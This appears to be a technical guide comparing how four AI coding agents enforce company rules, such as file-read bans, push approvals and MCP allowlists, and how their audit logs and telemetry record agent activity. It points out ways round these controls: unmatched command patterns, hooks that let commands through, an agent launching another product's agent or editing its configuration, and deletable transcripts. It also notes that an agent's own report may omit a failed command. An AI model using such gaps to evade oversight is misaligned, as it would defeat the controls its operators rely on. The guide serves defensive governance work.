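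The patterns need as much care as the settings. OpenAI's example, `*.env`, covers `production.env` but not `.env.local`, while a list with only `.env` and `.env.*` covers `.env.local` but misses `production.env`. Using both forms, as above, also blocks `.env.example`, which usually contains no secrets and may be needed by an agent to learn what settings a project expects. The starting folder can differ too. OpenAI's pattern starts at the top of the disk, while Anthropic gives `Read(./.env)` as a rule for the current directory alone, so a good test includes a file in a neighbouring project.

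Codex has a second way to write the same ban. OpenAI's *Permissions*, in its July version, describes permission profiles, a beta feature that combines file and network rules under one name. A profile can contain the line `"**/*.env" = "deny"`. But if any loaded configuration file still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex uses the old system and ignores the default profile, so one forgotten line in a developer's configuration can remove the ban. An administrator can prevent this by setting `allowed_permission_profiles`, which forces Codex to use profiles. On Linux and Windows, Codex may also need a limit on how many folders deep it searches for matching files before a command starts. A secret file below that depth would presumably stay readable.

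Cursor's equivalent is a file named `.cursorignore`, in which a team lists the paths to hide:

```text
.env
*.env
.env.*
```

This is only partial, because Cursor says it can't enforce the file's restrictions on terminal commands or MCP tools. SSH keys are normally stored outside the project. Cursor's External-File protection requires approval to read files there, so a developer could still allow it. Cursor recommends adding approvals and ordinary file permissions, but permissions help little when the agent runs under the account of the developer who owns the protected file.

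GitHub's governance guide describes no setting that bans reads of particular files. Copilot has a content-exclusion feature designed around suggestions and chat, but an administrator would have to test on each surface whether it applies to agents. The cloud agent can't read the developer's SSH keys because it works on a fresh machine that doesn't contain them, but it can still read any `.env` file committed to the repository.

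The "exact" ratings depend on what the two permitted MCP servers can access. OpenAI's permission profiles don't apply to MCP servers, and Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, so a permitted server that can open local files may still give an agent the contents of `.env`. The first rule holds only if neither server can do that.

### Approval before a push

Both Claude Code and Codex can require approval for commands that match a pattern. Teaching slides from UT Austin use `Bash(git push*)` for this purpose in Claude Code, and a fuller version looks like this:

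```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(git push*)", "Bash(git * push*)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "sandbox": { "autoAllowBashIfSandboxed": false }
}
```

The second pattern catches commands such as `git -C ../billing push`, where other words come between "git" and "push". It also catches a commit whose message mentions a push, so the developer gets an unnecessary prompt. Neither pattern catches a push run from inside a script called `release.sh`.

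The sandbox line fixes a conflict between the first two rules. By default, Claude Code automatically allows commands that can run inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, "ask" rules then apply only to commands that fall back to the normal permission process, such as those that need a network address outside the allowed list. If the company has put github.com on that list, a push can run inside the sandbox without a prompt. An administrator who turns on the sandbox to protect `.env` files could thus switch off approval for pushes. A sandbox that hides `~/.ssh` may also make an approved push fail, because a push over SSH usually needs files in that folder.

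The Codex version also needs more than the rule itself:

```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_approvals_reviewers = ["user"]
allow_managed_hooks_only = true

[rules]
prefix_rules = [
  { pattern = [{ token = "git" }, { token = "push" }], decision = "prompt", justification = "A person must approve pushes." },
]
```

A "prompt" rule in Codex can leave the decision to a model instead of a person, because Codex offers automatic approval review, which OpenAI defines as "model-based review of eligible approval requests before they proceed". Listing only "user" as a reviewer is meant to keep the decision with the developer. Claude Code's auto mode also lets a model make most decisions in the developer's place, but explicit "ask" and "deny" rules still apply there, according to Anthropic. The same written rule can therefore require a person's approval in one product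 and a model's approval in another.

Codex matches the first words of a command, so `git -C ../billing push` would probably escape this rule. Its requirements can also only require a prompt or forbid a command, never allow one, and when several rules match, the strictest applies. A company can pre-approve test runs for everyone through Claude Code's managed settings, but it has to put the Codex version in an ordinary rules file. The benefit of OpenAI's design is that a forgotten requirement can inconvenience developers but can't create a security hole.

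Cursor's editor has no documented setting that reserves pushes for a person. The mode Cursor recommends, Auto-review, runs allowlisted commands, sandboxes shell commands where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier that Cursor describes as best-effort. If `git push` isn't on the allowlist, it may go to the classifier. Cursor's Grok Bot has "Ask first" rules, but they don't cover the editor.

Copilot's managed settings can forbid the option that runs every command without asking, which generally keeps prompts in place but doesn't single out pushes. The cloud agent pushes its commits to GitHub as it works, before anyone reviews them, so it can't comply if the rule requires a person's approval for every push. If the company meant only that no agent's code may reach the main branch without a person's approval, GitHub can enforce that with a ruleset, a set of conditions that a repository imposes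 on changes.

Forbidding agents to push is easier to translate between tools than requiring approval. Claude Code can "deny" the command, Codex can mark it "forbidden", and a Cursor hook can block it. Developers then run the push themselves, which satisfies the original rule but adds one step per task. The patterns still miss pushes made inside scripts, and cloud agents need separate treatment.

### Two permitted MCP servers

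An allowlist of MCP servers is only as good as its way of recognising a server. If it checks names alone, a developer or an agent can give any server an approved name. OpenAI closes this gap by requiring both the name and an "identity" to match:

```toml
[mcp_servers.docs]
identity = { command = "company-docs-mcp" }

[mcp_servers.tickets]
identity = { url = "https://tickets.example.com/mcp" }
```

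A server's identity is the command that starts it if it runs on the laptop, or its web address if it is remote. Companies should avoid listing a general-purpose launcher such as `npx`, which downloads and runs packages, because OpenAI describes matching on the command but doesn't mention the package name that follows it. If the list is present but empty, Codex turns off every MCP server.

In Claude Code, the administrator lists the two servers in `allowedMcpServers` and sets `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true so that developers' own lists don't count. Anthropic warns that if that setting is on and no administrator has supplied a list, Claude Code loads every server that isn't on the banned list. A file named `managed-mcp.json`, through which the company supplies the servers itself, is stricter and matches the written rule most closely. PromptArmor describes this file as taking exclusive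 control, which also blocks the connectors that developers set up on Anthropic's website unless the administrator readmits them.

Cursor's dashboard has an MCP allowlist and can also restrict which tools each server offers, which is finer control than the rule requires. Cursor's hardening guide doesn't specify how the list identifies a server. A simple test is to set up a harmless server at a different address, give it the name of an approved one and see whether Cursor loads it. The other three products are worth testing the same way.

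GitHub's older mechanism is an MCP registry with a policy called "Registry only". GitHub acknowledges that the registry matches servers by name, that developers can bypass it, and that it doesn't apply to the cloud agent. It advises companies to treat the registry as a signal and a catalogue, "not a hard security boundary", and recommends rulesets that require review of changes to `mcp.json`, the file that lists a repository's servers. But a ruleset acts only when a change reaches GitHub, so a developer who edits the file locally, or adds a server in the editor's personal settings, can use the new server before anyone reviews it. GitHub's newer MCP limits in managed settings are stricter but also leave out the cloud agent, so a shared rule about MCP servers can only partly be applied in Copilot.

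### Hooks

Hooks come closest to a portable rule, because the company writes the decision in its own script rather than in each vendor's policy language. Codex's hooks are the most fully documented. OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026, lists ten events at which Codex can run a script: `SessionStart`, `SubagentStart`, `UserPromptSubmit`, `PreToolUse`, `PermissionRequest`, `PostToolUse`, `PreCompact`, `PostCompact`, `SubagentStop` and `Stop`. (A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts, and compaction shortens a long conversation.) `PreToolUse` matters most for enforcement because it runs before a command, a file edit or a call to an MCP server. `PostToolUse` runs afterwards and cannot undo the action.

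Suppose an agent in Codex proposes `git push origin main`. Codex starts the company's script and passes it a block of JSON containing the session's identifier, the working folder, the model, the permission mode, the name of the tool and the full command. The script looks for a push and replies:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
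    "permissionDecisionReason": "A person must push this branch."
  }
}
```

Codex then cancels the command. The script can also block it by exiting with code 2 and writing its reason to the error output.

If a script replies "ask" instead of "deny", Codex marks the hook as failed, reports an error and runs the command anyway, because it recognises "ask" but doesn't support it. A team could write such a script for a product that does support "ask", see it work there, and copy it to Codex, where every push would go through. This mistake is easy to make because the formats look alike. For example, the permission modes that Codex passes to a script, such as `acceptEdits` and `bypassPermissions`, have the same names as Claude Code's.

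Codex's hooks also miss some actions. OpenAI calls `PreToolUse` "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because an agent can often do the same work by another route. As of May, it caught simple shell commands but missed web searches and some of what ran through Codex's newer command mechanism. The calls it can intercept don't include a separate one for reading a file, so a script that protects `.env` would have to recognise every shell command that might open it. `deny_read` is therefore the better control for the first rule.

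Developers' own hooks can also weaken a policy. A `PermissionRequest` hook can approve a request before Codex shows the prompt, so a developer could write one that approves every push. This is why the Codex push settings above include `allow_managed_hooks_only`, which makes Codex ignore hooks from users, projects and plugins.

Someone also has to install the hook's script on each machine. Codex delivers the instruction to run a hook but not the script, which the company must install and update through device management. Cursor can distribute hooks itself on its Enterprise plan, and Cursor suggests using them to block commands, remove secrets and keep records. Claude Code's `allowManagedHooksOnly` limits a session to hooks from managed settings, the software development kit and plugins the company has forced on. GitHub describes Copilot's hooks as shell commands that run at key points in a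 session. Its examples are formatting, checking code style and logging, which are more conveniences than security controls.

A community adapter, agent-hooks-bridge, tries to run one script in several products by translating its input and output. Its published example for Codex writes the configuration to `.codex/hooks.toml`. OpenAI's May documentation says Codex looks for hooks in `hooks.json` and `config.toml`, so Codex might never read the adapter's file. Companies that use an adapter should check that a forbidden command fails in each product, because a successful installation doesn't show that the rule is enforced.

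### Instruction files

Many teams write rules in instruction files instead of settings. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md`, and Copilot reads `copilot-instructions.md`. The product adds the text to what the model sees, and the model usually follows it, but nothing stops an action that breaks the rules. GitHub's sample file includes the line "Do not modify CI/CD workflow files without explicit approval", which is a request to the model, though it reads like an access control. Claude Code's managed setting `claudeMd` adds the company's instructions to every session, but like Cursor's Team Rules, they are still suggestions to the model.

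GitHub warns that not every editor or cloud agent reads every type of instruction file, so one repository can produce different behaviour in different tools. Few projects seem to write instructions for several products. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest count of these files, covers 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot from 1,925 open-source repositories. Since every repository had at least one file, at most 378 had more than one, so at least 80% had instructions under only one of the three names. In those repositories, a security rule reaches other products only if they read the same file.

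Few of the files discuss security. Two members of the team independently sorted the contents of a random sample of 332 files into 16 categories, and a third settled their disagreements. Instructions about testing appeared in 75.9% of the files and instructions about security in 14.8%. The security category covers vulnerabilities and good practice for the software as a whole, so a reminder to check user input would count. The share of files that tell an agent to keep away from secrets could be much lower, but a company with a security team may write more such rules than open-source projects do.

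The files also change often. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had edited 59% to 67% of them more than once, depending on the product, mostly by adding text. Any later edit could change or remove a security rule, which is a good reason to follow GitHub's advice and require review of changes to the file.

The study counted what the files contain and didn't test whether agents obey them. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested how such files affect coding in three Python repositories. General guidance produced no measurable gain in correct solutions, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the guidance reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite. Instructions can evidently change how an agent works, so they are worth writing, but neither study shows that a company can rely on them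 to protect a password.

### The weakest-tool argument

If three products enforce a ban and a fourth doesn't, a developer can do the forbidden thing in the fourth. The company would then be only as well protected as its least restricted product, assuming all the products can reach the same files and services, developers are free to switch between them, and nothing outside the products blocks the act.

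The first rule meets all three conditions on an ordinary laptop. Claude Code may refuse to open `.env`, but Copilot runs under the same user account and can read the same file. Bans in the other three products still reduce accidental reads, though they offer little protection against anyone determined to get round them. If a company has 1,000 sessions a week and one in 500 reads a secret file by accident, it can expect two incidents a week. If the three restricted products account for 800 of those sessions, their bans cut the expected number to 0.4. The number climbs back towards two if developers respond to a refusal by repeating the task in the fourth product.

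An agent with terminal access can also switch products by starting another vendor's command-line agent, which brings its own, perhaps looser, permission rules. Claude Code's permission rules don't apply to the second agent, but its sandbox covers every program that a shell command starts, so a second agent launched inside the sandbox should be subject to the same ban on `.env`. An agent can also edit another product's configuration. Claude Code protects its own `.claude` folder, Cursor protects `.cursor`, and Codex's standard workspace profile makes `.codex` read-only, but it isn't clear that these protections cover the other products' folders. Policies in system folders are safer because changing them requires administrator rights.

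The argument fails when something outside the products blocks the action. If GitHub requires an independent review before any change reaches the main branch, it rejects direct pushes to that branch from all four products, so Cursor's lack of a push setting matters much less. The agent could still push to another branch unless its credentials are read-only. Administrators need to check which credentials they have limited. GitHub notes that restricting the token in the cloud agent's setup file affects only the setup stage, not the agent's later work.

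The argument does not always apply to SSH keys either. If a key is stored in a hardware device that never releases it, the fourth product has no key file to read, although an agent might still be able to have the device sign something.

The argument is strongest for the third rule. A company can make its own ticket server reject unapproved products, but it can't make an outside MCP server refuse connections from its developers. If one product can connect to any server, the company's code can leave through that product, regardless of what the other three allow, unless the network blocks the connection.

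## What does each tool record, and what does it leave out?

A company that can't block an action in every product may still find out afterwards that an agent took it. All four vendors offer what they call an audit log, but they use the term for different kinds of records. Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* describes a log of administrative changes that never contains prompts, agent output or generated code. Anthropic's audit log also records events without their content. GitHub's covers some of an agent's work, such as its commits, but not the steps in between. OpenAI uses "audit logs" for exports that contain Codex prompts and responses.

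All four vendors have an audit log, so a security team will learn more by asking whether the log includes details such as the prompt, the commands the agent ran, their results and who approved them. A company usually has these records only if it has turned on settings that are off by default.

### Cursor

Cursor's audit log requires the Enterprise plan. It records sign-ins, roles, API keys, team settings and changes to the MCP allowlist, with the time and usually the person responsible. For repositories on Origin, Cursor's own code-hosting service, it also records pushes and merges. An entry about a team hook includes the hook's script, so a password in the script would end up in the log. The log omits failed sign-ins, so it can't show that someone has been guessing passwords.

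Cursor's Enterprise plan also includes an OpenTelemetry export of the agents' activity. Cursor had dropped the beta label from the export's documentation by 26 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). An administrator enters the address of the company's collector, a server that receives telemetry, and Cursor's servers send it counts of tokens and tool calls, estimated costs, and logs of events such as model requests, hook runs and cloud agents' commits.

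Cursor's export omits prompts, responses and the contents of tool calls until an administrator allows them for the team and again for the particular collector. According to Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*, turning on "Conversation content" for a collector enables prompts and responses but leaves "Tool I/O" off, so the export still omits the contents of tool calls. Teams on Cursor's older version of Privacy Mode can't export content at all.

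Cursor's export has gaps even with every option on. For agents on a developer's computer, Cursor builds the records after each turn from a copy on its servers, and drops some or all of them if part of that copy is missing. The export leaves out code completion, inline edits and any subagents that a local agent starts. It cuts off each message at 32 KB, and the input and output of each tool call at 8 KB each. Recording Grok Bot's actions requires a separate setting, Action Recording, which is off by default.

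Hooks can also record activity. One of Cursor's sample scripts sends the company's own server a record of who submitted a prompt and when, and another sends the path of an edited file. Neither sends the prompt or the code, because Cursor advises companies to avoid logging content where they can. A company on the Teams plan has neither the audit log nor the export, so hooks are probably its best source of activity records.

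### Codex

OpenAI's Compliance API provides the main record of Codex's activity, which a company can fetch with its own software. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Governance and Observability* listed the contents of that record as prompts, responses, token counts and identifiers such as the user, time and model. The record covers people who sign in through ChatGPT, but omits sessions in which a developer or build job uses an API key instead.

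OpenAI lists no field for a command's exit code or output. The "responses" might include the commands the model requested. An administrator can check this in a sample export. Codex also has an OpenTelemetry export, which a company sets up separately. OpenAI's governance page doesn't mention it, so a team that follows only that page could miss it.

OpenAI also supplies usage statistics for up to the past 90 days, whereas the Compliance API keeps its records for up to 30. Two months after an incident, a company that hasn't saved its own copies could see how much someone used Codex on a particular day but not what they asked it to do.

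### Claude Code

Claude Code sends the company no telemetry until someone turns it on, which an administrator can do for everyone through managed settings. It then reports an event for each prompt, each permission decision and each completed tool call. By default, the prompt event gives only the prompt's length, and the tool events leave out commands and file paths. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes separate settings that add content:

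| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Prompts, and also Claude's replies unless `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` is 0 |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, file paths, names of MCP servers and full error messages |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | The contents of files and the output of commands, but only in traces (linked timings of each step), a beta feature |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Each request to the model in full, with the conversation so far |

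The permission events don't always show whether a person approved a command. If a developer chooses "don't ask again" in the terminal, Claude Code records that choice as the user's. It then applies the label "config" to later commands that match the saved rule, as well as to commands allowed by the company's policy or the session's permission mode. An investigator who sees "config" therefore can't tell whether the security team allowed the command or the developer did so weeks earlier.

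Claude Code's events include the developer's email address only if the developer signed in with a Claude account. If the developer used an API key or Amazon Bedrock, the events include a random identifier for the installation instead, unless the company adds names itself. Claude Code sends the events from developers' own machines, so developers can interfere with the export. If managed settings set the collector's address but not the exporter, a developer can still turn off the events in their own settings.

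#### Transcripts through the Compliance API

Anthropic also has a Compliance API, which it extended to Claude Code sessions in beta in August 2026 (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). Customers need an Enterprise plan, and the account's Primary Owner has to enable the API, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*.

According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, as of mid-November, the company saves conversations from developers' computers as they reach its servers, so nothing extra runs on those computers. The transcript contains prompts, replies, tool calls and the text of tool results, with each result cut to 10,000 bytes unless more is requested. It omits the model's private reasoning, the system prompt (the product's standing instructions to the model) and images.

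The API doesn't return Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's own cloud, use a Console API key, or go through another company's platform, such as Bedrock. Telemetry can fill part of this gap because it also works with API keys and Bedrock.

A transcript also shows only what passed between Claude Code and the model. If an agent runs a script that deletes 200 files and prints "done", the transcript contains the command and the word "done", but no list of the files unless the agent had already read the script or listed the folder. Companies need records from the computer itself to see what a program did after the agent started it.

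### GitHub Copilot

Session transcripts contain the steps missing from GitHub's audit log. When people assign a session to Copilot on GitHub, the session log shows the tools Copilot used and its internal reasoning, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Anthropic's transcripts leave out internal reasoning.

Since July 2026, some GitHub customers have been able to export prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's cloud agent, its terminal version and several code editors. A company can have GitHub stream this data to its SIEM, or can fetch the last 48 hours through an API. An administrator has to enable each route. Before July, according to GitHub's June governance guide, companies could read transcripts only on GitHub's website and couldn't export them.

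Session streaming was still in public preview on 25 November, according to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*. It was available to enterprises that create and control their users' GitHub accounts (managed users) and to those that use GitHub's data-residency service to choose where their data is stored. Other companies still can't export transcripts this way. GitHub puts the destination for session data in the audit log's settings, so a team that already receives audit events could wrongly assume that it receives the sessions too.

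Copilot can also export data through OpenTelemetry. Administrators turn the export on in Copilot's managed settings and choose which classes of optional data to include, all of which are off by default. One class adds the names of the user and the machine without any content, and others add prompts, responses or the contents of tool calls. In VS Code, administrators can choose among the content classes only for sessions that run through a component named Agent Host. For other local sessions, they have to capture all content or none.

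### How long the records last

The table covers the vendors' documentation from May to November 2026. A company that receives telemetry decides how long to keep it.

| Record | How long it remains available | How the company gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor audit log | Cursor states no overall limit | Spreadsheet file, API (up to 30 days per request) or streaming |
| Cursor telemetry | Cursor retries failed log deliveries for about 7 days | Cursor's servers send it |
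| Codex Compliance API | Up to 30 days | API |
| Claude Code telemetry | The company's choice | The developer's computer sends it |
| Claude Code transcripts on Anthropic's servers | 6 years, or the company's own limit. 30 days or less for customers under US health-privacy rules (HIPAA) | API |
| Claude Code transcripts on the laptop | 30 days, unless someone changes the setting | Someone copies the files |
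| Copilot audit log | GitHub advises streaming it for long-term storage | GitHub's website or streaming |
| Copilot session data | The last 48 hours through the API | API or streaming |

According to the June guide, administrators can view transcripts of Copilot sessions from the last 28 days on GitHub's website, while the November page describes a list of sessions from the last 24 hours. A filter may show older sessions, but a company shouldn't assume last week's transcripts are there without checking.

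Copilot's API returns only the last 48 hours of session data, so a weekend outage can leave a gap in a company's records. If the program that fetches the data stops at 6 pm on Friday and someone restarts it at 9 am on Monday, it can retrieve data only from 9 am on Saturday onward. The company loses the 15 hours before that, unless it was also streaming the data.

Turning on recording after an incident doesn't recover what came before. Cursor's export doesn't fill in earlier activity, and Anthropic captures transcripts on developers' machines only while the Compliance API is on. Anthropic therefore advises customers to set up recording before anyone gets access.

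### A failed command in each product's records

Suppose a developer asks an agent on a laptop to remove old data from a test database. The agent finds the wrong connection details and runs this command against the real one:

```bash
psql "postgresql://admin:S3cret@db.example.com/billing" -c "DROP TABLE invoices_2019"
```

The command would delete a table of invoices, but the database refuses because the account lacks permission. No data is lost, though the security team would still want to know that an agent tried this and could access a live password.

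With Claude Code's telemetry on and its content settings left alone, the company receives an event with fields like these (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "event.name": "tool_result",
  "session.id": "7c1e...",
  "user.email": "dev@example.com",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "success": "false",
  "error_type": "ShellError",
  "duration_ms": 840,
  "decision_source": "config",
  "tool_input_size_bytes": 148,
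  "tool_result_size_bytes": 71
}
```

The event shows that a shell command failed in this developer's session and that nobody answered a prompt about it at the time. It contains neither the command nor the database's reply. Agents routinely run commands that fail, because they run tests, read the errors and try again. A failed test run would produce almost the same event, so the security team couldn't sensibly set an alert for events like this one.

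Cursor's default telemetry contains less. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference* describes a count of tool calls, grouped by tool, outcome and usually user. The failed command would presumably add one to the count of failed shell calls. The count has no session identifier, so the company couldn't trace the failure to a particular conversation. Cursor's audit log would contain nothing about the command.

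The team would find the developer's prompt and Codex's response in Codex's Compliance API. If the response mentions that the database rejected the command to delete the table, a careful reader could work out what happened. But the response is the model's own account, and it might leave out the failure, for example if the agent then found the right database and finished the job.

GitHub's audit log doesn't contain individual commands. When Copilot's cloud agent runs a command, an administrator can read it and its output in the session transcript on GitHub's website without turning anything on. Sessions on a laptop don't appear there, so a company would need session streaming or telemetry to see the commands they ran.

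| Product | Default record of the failed command | What would add the command or the error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, telemetry on | A failed shell call, with the user, session and error category | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, or a transcript from the Compliance API |
| Codex, Compliance API | The prompt and the response | Possibly the separate OpenTelemetry export, which the company should test |
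| Cursor, telemetry on | Probably one more failed shell call in a total | Tool I/O |
| Copilot on a laptop, telemetry on | No command and no result | The optional classes for tool content, or session streaming |

If nobody has turned on telemetry or export, the best evidence of a Claude Code session is probably the transcript file on the developer's laptop. Anthropic says Claude Code stores these files as plain text. The developer can delete them, and so can an agent running under the developer's account.

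### How much should a company record?

The failed command also illustrates the main argument against recording everything. It contains the database password, so every system that stores the command also stores the password. If the company sends commands to its SIEM, everyone who can search the SIEM may be able to find the password. Prompts pose a similar problem because developers paste in customer records, error reports and sometimes remarks about colleagues.

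Cursor removes known types of credentials, email addresses and US social security numbers before it exports content, but warns that its scrubber can't recognise every secret. Without the email addresses, an investigator can no longer tell from the record whose account an agent looked up. Anthropic doesn't mask anything in the transcripts it returns, and it advises companies that collect tool details to filter them on their own servers.

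Recording can also mean that a vendor keeps data longer. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days, but it keeps transcripts captured for the Compliance API for six years unless the customer sets another limit. A company that turns on the Compliance API for security reasons should therefore choose a retention period at the same time.

Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least to keeping one transcript per session. Suppose a session makes 50 requests to the model and each adds 10 KB to the conversation. The transcript is then 500 KB, and 1,000 sessions a week produce about 0.5 GB. Cost matters more if the company records every request in full, because each one repeats the conversation so far. One session then takes up 10 + 20 + ... + 500 = 12,750 KB, about 25 times the size of the transcript.

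Investigators have a strong case for recording at least the commands. GitHub's governance guide recommends using transcripts to find the step where a session went wrong, and to spot agents that edit files outside their task or keep retrying failed commands. Counts and error categories aren't enough for either purpose. In the database example, a company without the command text might never learn that it needed to change the password.

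It makes sense for most companies to collect the user's identity, permission decisions and commands from every session, and to keep prompts and full transcripts where only a few people can read them. Claude Code and Copilot can capture tool details without prompts, and Cursor has separate switches for tool details and prompts. Codex's Compliance API supplies prompts and responses together, so the company has to limit who can read the export. Companies also need to record access to transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, each use of its Compliance API creates an event that identifies the key used.

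Commands need filtering before they reach the SIEM, and a company can test its filter with a made-up password. An administrator asks each agent to run a harmless command that contains the password, then searches the SIEM for that command. If the command appears with the password blanked out, the recording and the filter work. If the search finds nothing, the product probably isn't sending commands.

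## Can the records be joined into one account of what happened?

A company that records every session in all four products has four separate sets of records. To find out what happened, an investigator has to join them by matching entries that share a value, such as a person's account or a commit identifier. Sending everything to one SIEM puts the records in one place but doesn't supply those shared values.

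### Transport, field names and meaning

All four products can export data through OpenTelemetry, but their records are less alike than this suggests. Two products share a transport if one collector can receive data from both. They share field names if they use the same label for the same kind of data, such as the number of tokens in a request. They share meaning if the same label and value describe the same fact in both.

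OpenTelemetry's protocol mostly solves the problem of transporting the records. It carries metrics (numbers counted over time), logs (timestamped records) and traces (trees of timed steps, each called a "span"). Products differ in how much of this they use, and Cursor sends metrics and logs but no traces. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex exports nothing until someone configures it to. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026) adds that, as of April, Codex sent no telemetry when another program ran it as an MCP server.

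OpenTelemetry's "semantic conventions" are lists of agreed field names. The agreed name for input tokens is `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, but Claude Code uses `input_tokens`. A search for the agreed name finds nothing from Claude Code, and the SIEM reports no error because an empty result is valid.

The same term can mean different things in different products. Codex produces one trace per session, as Vaughan describes, while Claude Code starts a new one for each prompt. A developer who enters ten prompts in a single session of each product creates one trace in Codex and ten in Claude Code, so a chart of traces per developer would show ten times as much activity in Claude Code for the same work.

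The AI provider field has a similar problem. Under the conventions, telemetry about models on Amazon Bedrock should give the provider as `aws.bedrock`, but Claude Code's equivalent field always contains `anthropic`. A company that uses that field to count Bedrock sessions will find none.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

The conventions for generative AI are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had the status "Development" in April 2026, which means names can still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, published a history in May that lists changes to these conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. In June, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository with its own version numbers. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that this repository had no official release as of 21 August, so companies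 had no current version number to require from their vendors at that point.

Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, which is now required. Claude Code's documentation of September 2026 still lists the old name. Anthropic may still be following the rules, because OpenTelemetry tells products built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default and offer the newer ones as an option. That rule protects existing dashboards, but old and new names will coexist for as long as the conventions remain unstable, so a query has to look for both.

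GitHub Copilot's terminal version follows the conventions more closely than the other three products. Claude Code includes a few of the agreed names in its traces, usually as duplicates of its own. Codex uses its own event names, such as `codex.tool_result`. Cursor uses the prefix `cursor.` for nearly everything, but has a few standard names for repositories and commits.

### The Kovrr field test

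The most direct comparison is Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026). Kovrr sells AI risk management software, including a product that joins agents' telemetry to other records, so it has a commercial interest in finding that telemetry alone falls short. Its researchers gave the same task to five agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot's terminal version, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Cowork) and captured what each sent to a collector over six sessions. They did not test Cursor.

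Between 5% and 100% of span fields had standard `gen_ai` names, depending on the agent. Anthropic's documentation makes the low end plausible. It lists 29 fields for a model request in Claude Code, and four of them (14%) have standard names. Including the fields common to every span lowers the share further.

A product that adds useful fields of its own lowers its share, so a low share doesn't mean that the telemetry is poor. For example, Kovrr checked all 63 `gen_ai` fields and four MCP fields in the conventions and found none for an approval or any other human decision. Four of the five agents recorded approvals anyway, using their own field names, but Copilot, which conformed most closely to the conventions, did not. A company that kept only the standard fields would therefore discard the evidence of who allowed a command.

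Kovrr says Gemini CLI goes furthest because it separates approvals by a person from automatic ones. Claude Code also distinguishes the two, within the limits of its "config" label, and Codex's `source` field separates "user" from "config".

The test's findings on stability match those of the other sources. OpenTelemetry as a whole is mature, and the foundation that hosts it graduated the project on 21 May 2026. But Kovrr counted 80 changes to the generative AI repository in 60 days, and all 188 stability labels in that repository read "development".

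The findings on identity matter most for an investigation. Kovrr concluded that actions reported by Copilot and Gemini could be attributed to a person only if the company had built its own mapping. GitHub's managed settings now partly fix this for Copilot, because one of the optional classes of data adds the user's name.

Some of the results probably depend on the agents' settings. Kovrr reports that four of the five agents recorded the shell command and its output. Claude Code omits both by default, so if it was one of the four, the researchers must have turned that logging on.

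Kovrr also tested two vendor claims and found that neither was accurate. Copilot was supposed to stop exporting rather than send data over an unencrypted connection, but it sent 407 KB, including prompts, without a warning. Cowork was supposed to include prompts by default, but it included them on one surface and removed them on another, and Kovrr found no setting to control this. Anthropic's June documentation described prompts as always included. By August, Anthropic was describing a content-capture setting for Cowork, so either the setting was added after the test or Kovrr missed it.

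The test covered only six sessions for five agents, which is enough to show that a field exists but not how reliably it appears. No agent tried to avoid the recording, and the researchers didn't test telemetry settings imposed by an administrator. The results are for versions from August or earlier, and several of these products change their exports every few weeks.

### Which fields can link the records?

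The table below lists the fields an investigator could use to join records. It reflects documentation from September for Claude Code, April and May for Codex, and November for Cursor. For Copilot, GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* describes traces that connect the steps of a session. The Copilot field names in the table come from OpenTelemetry's naming conventions. Copilot's terminal version probably uses the same names, and a sample export would confirm whether it does.

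| What to match | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot (terminal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | `user.email` and `user.account_uuid` with a Claude account, otherwise only `user.id` | `user.email` and `user.account_id` in logs but not in traces | `cursor.user.account_id` and `cursor.user.email`, both optional | Only with an optional class of data |
| Session | `session.id` | `conversation.id` | `cursor.conversation.id`, in logs only | Probably `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
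| Agent | `service.name`, and `agent_id` for subagents in traces | `service.name` | `service.name` and `cursor.surface` | Probably `gen_ai.agent.name` |
| Tool call | `tool_use_id` | `call_id` | `cursor.tool_call.id`, only with Tool I/O on | Probably `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |
| Decision | `decision` and `source` | `decision` and `source` | Only for Grok Bot | None, according to Kovrr |
| Time | `event.timestamp` | Timestamp of the log record | Timestamp of the log record | Start and end of each span |
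| Repository | `vcs.repository.url.full`, off by default | None among the common fields | `vcs.repository.url`, for cloud agents only | Check in a sample |
| Commit | `vcs.ref.head.revision`, with tool details on | None among the common fields | `vcs.ref.head.revision`, for cloud agents on GitHub only | Check in a sample |

Claude Code and Cursor use different names for the repository field, but the values should match because both convert the address to lower case and remove passwords and the `.git` ending. A script that compares these values with addresses from GitHub may need to convert the GitHub addresses to lower case too, since GitHub displays capital letters.

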